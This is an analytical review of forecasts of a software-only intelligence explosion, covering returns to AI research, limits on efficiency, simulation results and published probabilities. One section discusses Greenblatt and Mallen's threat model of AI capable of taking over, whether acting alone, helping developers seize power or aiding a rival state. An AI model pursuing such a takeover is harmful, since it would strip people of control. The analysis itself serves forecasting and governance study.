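Davidson largely accepted this. He said the item covers all other possible improvements and is especially ungrounded. He had interviewed people about how software might surpass the brain, asked them to guess the size of each gain, and had others review the results. He agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulation allows, and thought a week of research and expert interviews could improve the estimate substantially. He still considered the list informative, because he could have found no large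 improvements on the brain but found several.

Finnveden also doubted that 14 orders of magnitude beyond the brain is extreme for technology at its limits, since the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors started out far worse than anything evolution had produced. By his estimate, the brain performs about 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, somewhat more than today's chips, and physics allows about 3 × 10¹⁹ for ordinary computing. That leaves roughly six orders of magnitude beyond the brain. The comparison is only suggestive, because energy use and learning are different problems and no comparable limit is known for learning.

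When Davidson reran the simulation with an upper bound of 16 orders of magnitude beyond the brain instead of 10, the chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points. The upper bound therefore matters mainly for estimating how likely the most extreme outcomes are.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude and better chip technology by about six, of which only two are available with current kinds of chips. Building more chips, powered by solar energy collected on Earth, could add another five. Software appears to have the most room, but the estimate for chip technology is based on a law of physics, while most of the estimate for software is based on a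 list of guesses. The case that software can improve by a few orders of magnitude is much stronger than the case for any particular maximum, because a few orders of magnitude can be supported by a comparison with human learning alone.

### The argument from running costs

Greenblatt bases his argument on the cost of running AI rather than training it. Nvidia's H100 chip, which rented for about $2 an hour when he wrote, performs roughly ten times as many operations a second as the 10¹⁴ he assumes the brain performs. If software were as efficient as the brain, each chip could run about ten human-level AIs, and the chips then being made could run tens of millions.

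Greenblatt estimates that AI could be between 100 and 10 million times as efficient as the human brain at work such as coding and engineering. AI already beats people at many narrower tasks, and by learning on many chips in parallel it can get far more training than fits into a human lifetime. Brains are also noisy, have limited memory, and devote much of their capacity to the senses. He concludes that limits on efficiency are not close to blocking a software-only singularity.

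His two to seven orders of magnitude are for running efficiency, so they can't be compared directly with Davidson and Houlden's four to ten beyond the brain. A developer can often improve running efficiency by using more computation in training, for instance by training a smaller model for longer. Each step of a task also takes some minimum amount of computation, however little the model needed to learn it. And better training methods can make a model smarter without reducing the computation needed to run it.

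A huge gain in training efficiency wouldn't increase the number of AI researchers by as much. If the first automated researchers match the brain's efficiency per operation, Greenblatt's figures imply that the same chips could run at most 10 million times as many researchers of the same ability, or seven orders of magnitude more. The middle of Davidson and Houlden's range is 11 orders of magnitude in training efficiency, which they convert to 22 in worker equivalents. At least 15 of those 22 would have to come from researchers being smarter. The brain comparison only covers ability up to the human level, so it is no evidence that greater ability can be worth that much.

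### Whether 2026 training runs change the starting point

The estimate depends directly on how much compute it takes to train the first automated researchers. In its note on physical limits, Forethought assumed 10²⁹ operations instead of 10²⁸, which made the AI's training five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning instead of four. Adding the same four to ten orders of magnitude for improvements beyond the brain's efficiency gave a total of 9 to 15.

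Radar Digital reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train, which is evidence for the opposite view. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement covers only most of the models, so the strongest could have used more. He guesses about 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5.0 and 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a larger model that Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027.

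Other developers may use more compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 became the first model trained with over 10²⁶ operations in February 2025, and Epoch's trend implied around 30 such models by the start of 2027. That count relies on outside estimates, which have typically been too high for Claude.

None of these models can do everything human researchers do, so we can't tell from their training compute how much full automation will take. If it arrives with a training run of 10²⁷ operations, the gap to human learning is three orders of magnitude and the total distance is around 5 to 15. With 10²⁶, the gap is two and the total is around 4 to 14. Both gaps fall in the lower half of the two to six orders of magnitude that Davidson and Houlden allow for this part, so the new figures make that half more likely.

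A smaller training run could also leave more room to grow on the same chips. A company that automated research with a training run of 10²⁷ operations might own enough hardware for a run of 10²⁸, if it took chips away from experiments and customers or trained for longer. The larger run would raise effective compute tenfold without new hardware or better software, making up for the order of magnitude lost to the lower starting point.

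## How many orders of magnitude the acceleration would last

Acceleration ends when r falls to 1. How much software improves before then depends on where r starts, how far away the limits of software are, and how r declines in between. Davidson and Houlden of Forethought assume that each doubling of software lowers r by the same amount, and that r reaches zero when software reaches its limits. After half the doublings needed to reach the limits, r has halved, so doubling cumulative research yields half as many doublings of software as it did at the start.

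### The length of the accelerating phase

Let D be the distance to the limits when AI research is first fully automated, in orders of magnitude of training efficiency, and let r₀ be the value of r at that moment. After x orders of magnitude of improvement,

r = r₀ × (1 − x/D)

Setting r to 1 and solving for x gives

length of the acceleration = D × (1 − 1/r₀)

Davidson and Houlden estimated a range for D by comparing AI training with human learning, and the middle of that range is 11. With that value, the acceleration lasts 1.8 orders of magnitude if r₀ is 1.2 (their median), 4.5 if r₀ is 1.7, and 6.4 if r₀ is 2.4. Each of these lengths doubles when measured in worker equivalents.

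When r₀ is only slightly above 1, it affects the length of the acceleration more than the distance to the limits does. If r₀ is 1.2, moving the limits from 11 to 16 orders of magnitude away lengthens the acceleration by only 0.8 orders of magnitude, whereas raising r₀ to 1.7 lengthens it by 2.7. The distance matters more when r₀ is high. If r₀ is 2.4, moving the limits by the same amount adds 2.9 orders of magnitude.

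Software keeps improving after the acceleration ends, but more and more slowly. The table shows results for three starting values, with D at 11, an initial speed-up of 8 and p at 0.3. Each order of magnitude in training efficiency counts as two in worker equivalents.

| r₀ | Length of the acceleration | Time it takes | Peak pace, relative to the start | Total gain before progress falls back to its pre-automation pace |
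|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.8 orders of magnitude | 4 months | 1.25 times | 6.3 orders of magnitude |
| 1.7 | 4.5 | 5 months | 4.5 times | 8.7 |
| 2.4 | 6.4 | 3.5 months | 28 times | 10.1 |

An acceleration that covers more orders of magnitude doesn't necessarily take more time. The one in the table that covers the most ends soonest, because its later doublings are so short. In the median case, hardly anyone would notice the acceleration itself. The pace of progress jumps to eight times its old level when automation arrives and rises slowly to ten times over four months. It then declines, and most of the total gain comes during this decline.

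Davidson and Houlden predict that a software explosion will probably last "at least several" orders of magnitude, whereas Erdil and Barnett doubt that it would last more than one. With Davidson and Houlden's median inputs, their prediction is true of the total gain, but it looks inconsistent with the formula if it is read as describing the acceleration, which covers fewer than two orders of magnitude.

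The formula also applies to a narrower kind of explosion, in which software makes AI more efficient to run but not smarter. Davidson and Houlden put r for running efficiency alone at between 1 and 2. The top of Greenblatt's range for improvement on the brain is seven orders of magnitude. If the limits on running efficiency are that far away, the acceleration lasts for 2.3 orders of magnitude when r₀ is 1.5, and there is no acceleration when r₀ is 1.

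### The duration curve

Nobody knows r₀, so a single length is less useful than the probability of each length. The acceleration lasts at least L orders of magnitude if r₀ is at least 1/(1 − L/D). Davidson and Houlden spread their probability for r₀ evenly on a log scale from 0.4 to 3.6, so the chance of an acceleration at least that long is

[ln 3.6 + ln(1 − L/D)] / ln 9

or zero where the formula gives a negative number. The curve below is a new calculation from their inputs, not one of their published results. The middle column fixes D at 11, and the last column spreads D evenly from 6 to 16, as their simulation does.

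| The acceleration lasts at least | Probability if D is 11 | Probability if D is between 6 and 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (it starts at all) | 58% | 58% |
| 1 order of magnitude | 54% | 54% |
| 2 | 49% | 48% |
| 3 | 44% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 35% |
| 5 | 31% | 26% |
| 6 | 22% | 19% |
| 7 | 12% | 13% |
| 8 | 0% | 8% |
| 10 | 0% | 2% |

The curve falls slowly at first. An acceleration that starts has about a three-in-four chance of lasting at least three orders of magnitude, and with D at 11 its median length is 5.2 orders of magnitude. This is longer than the 1.8 implied by the median r₀ because that median also includes the 42% of cases in which progress never accelerates. Among the cases where r₀ is above 1, the median r₀ is about 1.9.

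The probability that the acceleration lasts eight or more orders of magnitude is zero because the inputs are cut off. The highest r₀ allowed, 3.6, gives a length of 7.9 orders of magnitude when D is 11. If r₀ could be 5, or the limits could be 20 orders of magnitude away, longer accelerations would have some probability.

Davidson and Houlden chose the range for r₀ by judgement, and its width accounts for much of the upper part of the curve. Being more certain that r₀ is near the median of 1.2, just above the threshold, makes acceleration more likely but a long acceleration much less likely. With D at 11, if the range extends only a factor of two each way from that median, from 0.6 to 2.4, the chance that progress accelerates rises from 58% to 63%, while the chance that it accelerates for at least six orders of magnitude falls from 22% to 6%.

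### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden report how much progress would fit into a given time, rather than how long it would accelerate. Each run of their simulation draws four numbers at random:

- the initial speed-up, from 2 to 32, with a median of 8
- r₀, from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2
- the distance to the limits, from 6 to 16 years' worth of overall progress at recent rates, or about as many orders of magnitude
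- p, the number of times the pace doubles when parallel labour doubles, from 0.15 to 0.6, with a median of 0.3

The distance is distributed uniformly across its range, and the other parameters are distributed uniformly on a log scale. The program then doubles software repeatedly. After each doubling, it lowers r by the fixed step and uses the new r to calculate how long the next doubling takes. In the simulation, hardware never grows and nobody pauses to check that the new systems are safe.

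The table shows the share of runs in which a given amount of overall AI progress happens within one year or four months. The last two rows come from the variant in which AI's contribution builds up over five years instead of arriving all at once.

| Progress achieved | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |
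| At least 3 years' worth, gradual automation | 59% | 48% |
| At least 10 years' worth, gradual automation | 32% | 24% |

The paper's tables differ by a percentage point in places. The main results give 57% and 18% for one year, but the tables that compare the main model with its variants give 56% and 17% for the same case. Davidson and Houlden advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

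AI went from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT in three years, and from there to o3, an early reasoning model, in another three. An intelligence explosion that produced that much progress would start from systems that already match top human experts in AI research.

The 57% chance of three years' progress in one year is almost the same as the 58% chance that progress accelerates, but this is a coincidence. Making three years of overall progress in one year on fixed hardware takes six years' worth of software progress, so software has to improve at six times its old pace on average. With a speed-up of 16 and an r₀ of 0.9, this happens even though software progress slows down the whole time. With a speed-up of 2 and an r₀ of 1.3, progress accelerates for two and a half orders of magnitude but peaks at only about three times the old pace.

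Software can make ten years of progress in one year only if its limits are at least ten orders of magnitude away, which is true in 60% of draws, and returns stay favourable until it is close to them. The 18% chance of making that much progress is much higher than the 2% chance that the acceleration lasts ten orders of magnitude. So in most runs that reach ten years of progress, the last part of the gain must come after the pace has peaked, when progress is slowing but still extremely fast.

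Thirty years of progress in one year is impossible in this simulation, because the limits are never more than 16 years' worth of progress away. Davidson and Houlden say that much progress would take either 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains or, more likely in their view, a "major paradigm shift" that allows huge progress without much more effective compute. Their model leaves out both such shifts and the possibility that current methods stop working soon after full automation, so they expect it to underestimate the chance of extreme outcomes in both directions.

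The gradual variant gives a much higher chance of ten years' progress, which Davidson and Houlden attribute to its more aggressive inputs. It begins before full automation, with a median r of 1.7 and software 14 orders of magnitude from its limits. After three orders of magnitude of progress, 11 remain, as in the main version, but the straight-line rule has lowered r only to 1.34. The main version starts with an r of 1.2 because Davidson and Houlden assumed a distance of ten orders of magnitude, not 14, when they allowed for the same early progress. This small difference in r extends the remaining acceleration from 1.8 orders of magnitude in the main version to 2.8 in the gradual one.

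### If returns do not fall in a straight line

There is little evidence that returns fall in a straight line. Davidson and Houlden write that this assumption "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might worsen while software is still far from its limits if many of the remaining improvements need experiments too large for a fixed stock of chips. They might instead stay close to their starting value until software is within one order of magnitude of its limits. Greenblatt expects returns to drop sharply near the limits, which is closer to the second possibility.

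The table shows how much the shape matters by keeping D at 11 and the same range for r₀, and changing only the path r takes from its starting value to zero. The two curved paths are illustrations.

| How r declines | Length if r₀ is 1.2 | Length if r₀ is 1.7 | Chance of at least 3 | Chance of at least 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly early: r₀ × (1 − x/D)² | 1.0 | 2.6 | 29% | 0% |
| In a straight line | 1.8 | 4.5 | 44% | 22% |
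| Mostly late: r₀ × (1 − (x/D)²) | 4.5 | 7.1 | 55% | 42% |
| Not until the last order of magnitude | about 10 | about 10 | 58% | 58% |

The chance that progress accelerates is 58% in every row because it depends only on r₀, but the length of the acceleration varies tenfold. If returns hold until the end, progress keeps accelerating until software is near its limits, even when r₀ is barely above 1, so a long acceleration is as likely as any acceleration at all. Acceleration may be just as likely to start when returns fall early, but it can't last six orders of magnitude.

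A late decline in returns, as in Greenblatt's view, would also keep r₀ near 1.7, because Davidson and Houlden's reduction to 1.2 depends on returns falling steadily before full automation. The acceleration would then last 7.1 orders of magnitude, instead of the 1.8 in their median case.

The shortage of compute for experiments would shorten the acceleration. With an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 0.83 or 0.91, an acceleration that began with r at 1.7 ended after about one or two orders of magnitude of training efficiency, compared with 4.5 for the straight line. That calculation didn't include any limits on software. So if compute for experiments is a real constraint, r probably reaches 1 long before those limits have much effect, and the early-decline row is the closest of the four.

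Researchers can't easily tell from past data what shape the decline in r takes. Software has improved by only a few orders of magnitude over the period they have measured, and a slow early decline would be hard to distinguish from the large errors in the estimates of r.

### *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) modelled the same feedback loop in *AI 2027*, using milestones in ability instead of orders of magnitude. In their scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a single year, 2027. They considered that year the most likely at the time, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. By a rough calculation, Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median *AI 2027* forecast.

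The AI Futures Project's later *AI Futures Model* (2025) focuses on research taste, or judgement about which experiments to run. The group expects improvements in taste to drive any software explosion, since better coding helps less and less once a company is short of compute for experiments. It uses the term "taste-only singularity" for the case where progress would speed up from better taste alone, with no extra coding or compute. Whether that would happen depends on how fast AI's taste improves as effective compute grows and how fast good ideas get harder to find.

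The AI Futures Project measures acceleration by b, the time AI takes to double its speed-up of research divided by the time the previous doubling took. If b is below 1, progress accelerates. In the model behind *AI 2027*, b was about 0.7. In the median case of the project's newer model, b is 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last and there is no taste-only singularity. But b is below 1 in 38% of the simulations and below 0.7 in 17%.

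These figures can be converted roughly into r. In the growth law, with the speed-up defined as the factor by which AI multiplies research effort,

b = 2^(1/r − 1)

A b of 0.7 corresponds to an r of about 2.1, and a b of 1.2 to an r of about 0.8.

| | Median r | Chance that r is above 1 | Chance that r is above 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, median inputs | 2.1 | | |
| AI Futures Model, taste alone | 0.8 | 38% | 17% |
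| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 58% | 25% |

The comparison slightly favours Davidson and Houlden's estimates, because they include every way AI adds to research labour, while the middle row includes only taste. Even so, the newer model clearly predicts less acceleration than *AI 2027* did. Most of the change comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. The AI Futures Project based that estimate on how fast AI has moved through the range of human performance on other measures.

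The calculation ignores the limits of intelligence, so neither b nor the 38% indicates how long an acceleration would last. If those limits were 11 orders of magnitude away and returns fell linearly, an acceleration starting with a b of 0.7 would last about 5.7 orders of magnitude.

The full AI Futures Model includes limits, but it also includes growth in the company's compute, so its forecasts of how soon superintelligence arrives aren't forecasts of a software-only singularity. Eli Lifland's version gives a 26% chance that AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance that this takes under three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% to account for factors the model omits. One of the main reasons was that AI would also automate hardware research and production, which could bring superintelligence within three years even without a taste-only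 singularity.

Growing compute can make AI far more efficient without any explosion. In most simulations in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035. This gain of three to seven orders of magnitude is as large as many of the accelerations above, but it takes years and depends on new chips.

The milestones can be translated very roughly into orders of magnitude. The AI Futures Project counts an AI as superintelligent if it beats the best people at nearly every kind of mental work by twice the gap between them and a typical professional. Davidson and Houlden, drawing on Greenblatt's estimates, suggest that a million-fold gain in effective compute would put AI researchers about three such gaps above the top human expert. If each order of magnitude adds the same amount of ability, two gaps take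 about four orders of magnitude. With D at 11, the duration curve gives a 38% chance that the acceleration lasts that many orders of magnitude. But in the median case software gains four orders of magnitude in about nine months, more than half of them after progress begins to slow. Superintelligence, at least at AI research, could therefore arrive after the acceleration is over.

### The forecasts of late 2026

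For most of 2026 the group's forecasts changed little. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the quantitative measures in *AI 2027* ran at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. They later revised this to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their expected dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

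Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. They estimate that the assessment implies overall AI progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", which would make human researchers unnecessary, to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

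One of their methods is to keep only the simulations that match METR's estimate and see what happens next in them. In these simulations, automation has had a strong early effect. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 version, such simulations also tended to have faster explosions. Among those that fully automated coding by 2027, 35% had a b below that of *AI 2027*, compared with 17% of all simulations. Part of that link comes from correlations the modellers specified themselves, and Kokotajlo said at the time that he wasn't sure the link was correct. Early automation in the model is therefore weak evidence for a long acceleration in reality.

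In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects full automation much sooner than he did before, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating on fixed compute. AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of compute, which he thinks rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. It doesn't rule out bottlenecks that take effect later, which he always considered the most plausible kind. He also still thinks progress might be much slower if companies couldn't keep scaling up training and benefiting from algorithms that work only at larger scales. METR's evidence therefore raises the chance that the acceleration lasts for at least one order of magnitude by more than it raises the chance that it lasts for at least five.

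In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research and are no evidence that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly lead to AI that beats experts at everything else. That step might depend on collecting data in fields outside AI research. Tadepalli also thinks growth in compute for experiments is a likely cause of the recent acceleration. If so, some of the speed-up would disappear if hardware were fixed.

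## What published probabilities refer to

In an online exchange in early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt put the chance that a software-only singularity is feasible at about 60%, counting only explosions that raise effective compute more than 500-fold above trend. Davidson's range for r in the same exchange implies 58%, which confused another participant who had understood his figure to be about half of Greenblatt's. Davidson explained that he had meant only that r would be above 1 when AI first automates all AI research, and that the explosion might not last long even then.

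Two other estimates of about 60% are for different events. Davidson and Houlden of Forethought estimate the chance that software alone produces three years of AI progress in one year, which can happen even if progress never accelerates. Greenblatt and Mallen estimate the chance that a developer builds AI capable of taking over before AI has greatly expanded the world's chip production.

A fifth 60% estimate is about automation itself, which the other estimates mostly assume. Blockport's *Anthropic Co‑Founder Predicts AI Could Self‑Improve by 2028* reports that Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to build and train its own successors by the end of 2028. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) cites the rise in AI's time horizon from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. His forecast doesn't cover whether progress would accelerate afterwards. In Redwood Research's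 *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt gave a bit below a 30% chance of a similar event, full automation of AI research by the end of 2028.

| Who and when | Probability | Event | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, early 2025 | about 60% | A software-only singularity that raises effective compute more than 500-fold above trend is feasible | Fixed compute for research, no deadline |
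| Davidson, 2025 | about 60% | r is above 1, so progress starts to accelerate | Full automation, fixed compute |
| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | about 60% | At least 3 years of AI progress in one year | Full automation, fixed compute, no human pauses |
| The same | about 20% | At least 10 years of AI progress in one year | The same |
| Davidson, 2025 | 10–40% | Effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year | Gains from software alone |
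| Greenblatt and Mallen, early 2025 | 75% feasible, 60% in practice | AI capable of taking over, before AI labour has raised compute production more than tenfold above trend | AI that dominates top human experts before 2040 |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | 38% of simulations | Better research taste alone makes progress accelerate | No limits on intelligence |
| Tadepalli, October 2026 | 49% of simulation draws | Acceleration that never stops | Fixed compute and human labour |
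| Clark, May 2026 | 60% | AI builds and trains its own successors by the end of 2028 | None |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | a bit below 30% | AI research is fully automated by the end of 2028 | None |

A probability that assumes full automation has to be multiplied by the chance of full automation by a given date to get the overall probability for that date. Suppose Davidson's 60% applies whenever automation arrives. Clark's forecast then gives a 36% chance that AI research is automated by the end of 2028 with r above 1, and Greenblatt's gives a little under 18%. The overall probability can rise without any change in the conditional one. For example, Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to make human researchers unnecessary in 2027, which makes an early software-only singularity more likely even if their view of r hasn't changed.

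### What a minimum length does to the probability

A 500-fold improvement is 2.7 orders of magnitude. With Davidson and Houlden's range for r, returns declining linearly, and limits 11 orders of magnitude away, progress has a 58% chance of accelerating at all and a 45% chance of accelerating for 2.7 orders of magnitude. Accelerating for that long requires a starting r of at least 1.33. If the distance to the limits is instead distributed uniformly between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude, the 45% falls to 44%.

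The threshold matters more if most of r's decline comes early than if most of it comes late. With an early decline, as in the duration curve's most pessimistic case, the chance of a 500-fold gain (2.7 orders of magnitude) is 33%. With a late decline, it is 55%, almost the same as the chance that acceleration starts. Greenblatt expects a late decline, so his 60% for a 500-fold gain and Davidson's 60% for any acceleration could both come from similar estimates of r's starting value.

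The 45% counts only the improvement made while progress is speeding up, whereas Greenblatt's estimate was for a singularity that "goes for >500x effective compute gains above trend", which could also include improvement made after the pace peaks. Counting that later improvement makes the condition much easier to meet. With an initial speed-up of 8 and p at 0.3, software gains 4.8 orders of magnitude before progress falls back to its old pace, even if r starts barely above 1. The old trend in software would have supplied about 1.4 of those, leaving 3.4 above trend. Nearly every acceleration would then qualify, so the probability would be close to 58%.

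The words "above trend" make the condition harder to meet if only the accelerating phase counts. Greenblatt assumed that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, so an acceleration lasting a year would have to improve software 1,750-fold to finish 500-fold above trend, which lowers the probability to 42%. If the trend also includes his fourfold yearly growth in hardware, software has to improve 7,000-fold and the probability is 39%. The same inputs can therefore give anything from 39% to 58%, depending on how one reads "above trend".

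### AI that could take over without a massive expansion of compute

Greenblatt and Mallen define their event by whether AI is capable of taking over, rather than by how fast software improves. They count an AI as capable if it would have more than a 25% chance of succeeding in a world where nobody else had powerful AI. The AI could act alone, help its developers seize power, or work with a rival of the United States.

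A software-only singularity is one way to reach that point without a massive expansion of compute, but there are others. A one-time speedup from automation might be enough, even if software progress didn't accelerate any further. A new method could start a period of fast progress, as reasoning models seemed to do in 2024. A developer with weak competitors could get there slowly. Greenblatt and Mallen also think a software-only singularity might not be enough, because it could be too slow to keep a developer competitive without more chips.

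Greenblatt initially gave a 50% chance that a software-only singularity is feasible and a 75% chance that AI capable of taking over without the expansion is feasible. If both figures assume the same conditions, at least 25 of those 75 percentage points must come from cases where a software-only singularity isn't feasible.

The event can also occur while the supply of AI chips grows, because Greenblatt and Mallen don't count switching existing factories from phone chips to AI chips as an expansion of compute production. When they wrote, AI accounted for about 15% of production on the most advanced lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. Converting the rest would have raised AI chip output more than sixfold.

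One reader objected that existing AI might already meet the definition. If a company or country could be sure that nobody else would ever have powerful AI, it would have an enormous advantage and could build stronger systems at its own pace. Greenblatt agreed that the definition was problematic and suggested that an AI is capable of taking over once plausible interventions on human institutions, made within a few months, could no longer prevent a takeover. The reader replied that this definition had the same problem, since China would be hard to stop if no other country could build powerful AI. The 75% is therefore less precise than it looks, and Greenblatt and Mallen said they might well change their numbers as they thought more about what a takeover requires.

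Another reader questioned the probability itself. Past progress came from increasing chips, spending and algorithms together, and the reader saw no reason why algorithmic progress should outpace the other two just as AI became capable of taking over. Full automation could be a reason, because it completes the feedback loop. The objection is stronger against the routes that don't involve automation.

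### Feasible is not the same as likely to happen

Greenblatt and Mallen give a 75% chance that a developer could manage without a massive expansion of compute, and a 60% chance that one would do so in practice. Together these imply an 80% chance that a developer who could manage without the expansion would do so. They expect this because expanding chip production is slow and difficult. Most other estimates of a software-only singularity concern what would happen if nobody interfered.

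Davidson and Houlden's simulation, for instance, has no pauses for human review, and the effect of adding them depends on how long each review takes. If r starts at 1.7 and the initial speed-up is 8, their model's first four tenfold gains in training efficiency take about 59, 36, 24 and 19 days. With a 30-day review after each gain, they would take 89, 66, 54 and 49 days. Progress would still accelerate, but the four gains would take eight and a half months instead of four and a half. If the first review took 30 days and each later one took twice as long as the last, because more capable systems needed more checking, the gains would take 89, 96, 144 and 259 days, so progress would slow down from the start even though r was well above 1.

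Governments could also intervene. Chan and colleagues suggest that they consider limits on how much AI capabilities can increase within a given period, safety requirements for continuing development, and ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. A strictly enforced limit of one year's normal progress per year would rule out three years of progress in one, whatever the value of r. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except one it favoured. That company could still go through a software-only singularity.

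Companies might hold back voluntarily, or use their AI to serve customers instead of doing research. Competition discourages this, since a company that paused could lose its lead. None of the probabilities of acceleration in the table measures how likely a company is to pause.

Growing compute could make it hard to tell whether a software-only singularity was feasible. A company whose software could improve faster and faster on fixed chips would probably buy more chips anyway, and outsiders would see only the combined effect. Greenblatt points out that if AI labour then expanded chip production more than tenfold, the outcome would count as a massive expansion of compute, even if a software-only singularity had been feasible.

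More chips can also make progress accelerate when a software-only singularity isn't feasible. Suppose r is 0.9, so progress would slow on fixed hardware, and automation has only doubled the pace of software progress. With Davidson and Houlden's middle values for labour's share and the losses from parallel work, progress accelerates if compute for experiments grows about 1.9-fold a year. OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year from 2022 to 2025. So if AI progress sped up after full automation, that wouldn't show that software improvements alone were enough.

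### Positions without a number

In September 2026, Chan and 21 colleagues concluded that existing evidence is consistent with "a coherent pathway" to a software-driven intelligence explosion. The group includes the machine learning researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years and possibly all of it, but they call the evidence preliminary and give no probability that an explosion follows. They want governments to prepare because the consequences could be extreme and there might be no time to act once an explosion had begun, reasons that apply even if an explosion is less likely than not.

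Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and Clark, define an intelligence explosion as one that compresses years of progress into "months or less", and acknowledge that the term is hard to define precisely. Davidson's and Clark's own figures can't be taken as the group's. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the outcomes that fit this definition have probabilities ranging from 57% (three years' progress within a year) to 12% (ten years' progress within four months).

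Chan and colleagues also note that large changes can happen without acceleration. They estimate that after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated research workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He expects automated AI research to compress so much progress into one year that AI soon afterwards matches the best human experts in every field. He expects this by 2030 and considers 2027 plausible. His forecast is confident, but it concerns AI's capabilities and doesn't require hardware to stay fixed. Someone could agree with him and still think r is below 1, if the initial speed-up and new chips were enough to reach that level of capability.

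In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on capabilities. In medicine, for example, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They see such delays as a reason to look for institutional reforms, such as faster ways to test drugs.

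This view is mostly about what happens outside AI companies, so it is compatible with a software-only singularity. Software could improve a thousandfold in a data centre while hospitals and courts worked much as before. But if people inside an AI company had to approve or understand each new system, slow human decisions would delay the research too.

Kapoor and colleagues also question how close AI is to doing all AI research. They see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents produced. But Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, though they note that workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. Kapoor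 and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models. A run of accepted papers would suggest that full automation is closer, but it would not show whether r is above 1.

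## How to revise the estimates when a new consideration arrives

A new argument or measurement can change the chance that progress accelerates, the number of orders of magnitude the acceleration lasts, or both. So a revision should cover the whole duration curve, which gives a probability for every length.

With Davidson and Houlden's range for r and limits 11 orders of magnitude away, the curve gives a 58% chance that progress accelerates at all, 44% that it accelerates for at least three orders of magnitude, and 22% for at least six. If a new argument persuades someone to lower every value of r by a quarter, the range of 0.4 to 3.6 becomes 0.3 to 2.7, and the three probabilities fall to 45%, 31% and 9%.

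Suppose instead that the range for r was right, but software can improve only half as far before it reaches its limits. The chance that progress accelerates stays at 58%, because it depends only on r. The chance that it accelerates by at least three orders of magnitude halves to 22%, and six orders of magnitude become impossible. Publishing only the chance of acceleration would hide this change.

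The table adds two more cases. The last column gives the median length, in orders of magnitude, among the cases where progress does accelerate.

| Revision | Starts | At least 3 | At least 6 | Median length if it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 44% | 22% | 5.2 |
| Every r lowered by a quarter | 45% | 31% | 9% | 4.3 |
| Distance to the limits halved | 58% | 22% | 0% | 2.6 |
| Both of these | 45% | 9% | 0% | 2.2 |
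| An even chance that acceleration stops after 2 | 58% | 22% | 11% | 2.0 |

Lowering r reduces each of the three probabilities by 13 percentage points. That is less than a quarter of the chance that acceleration starts, but more than half of the chance that it lasts six orders of magnitude. The reductions are equal because r is spread evenly on a log scale. If the distribution peaked near its median of 1.2, the chance that acceleration starts would fall by more points than the chance that it lasts six orders of magnitude.

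### Which part of the curve moves

Before changing an estimate, it helps to ask which parameter the new consideration affects, whether it applies immediately or only after software has improved a lot, and whether the historical data already reflect its effect.

| Consideration | What it changes | When it acts | Already in the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find | r | From the start | Yes |
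| Better software makes AI researchers smarter | r | From the start | No, since it did not make human researchers smarter |
| Chips for experiments run short | r | Mostly later | No, since companies kept adding chips |
| AI could learn far more efficiently than the brain | Distance to the limits | Later | No |
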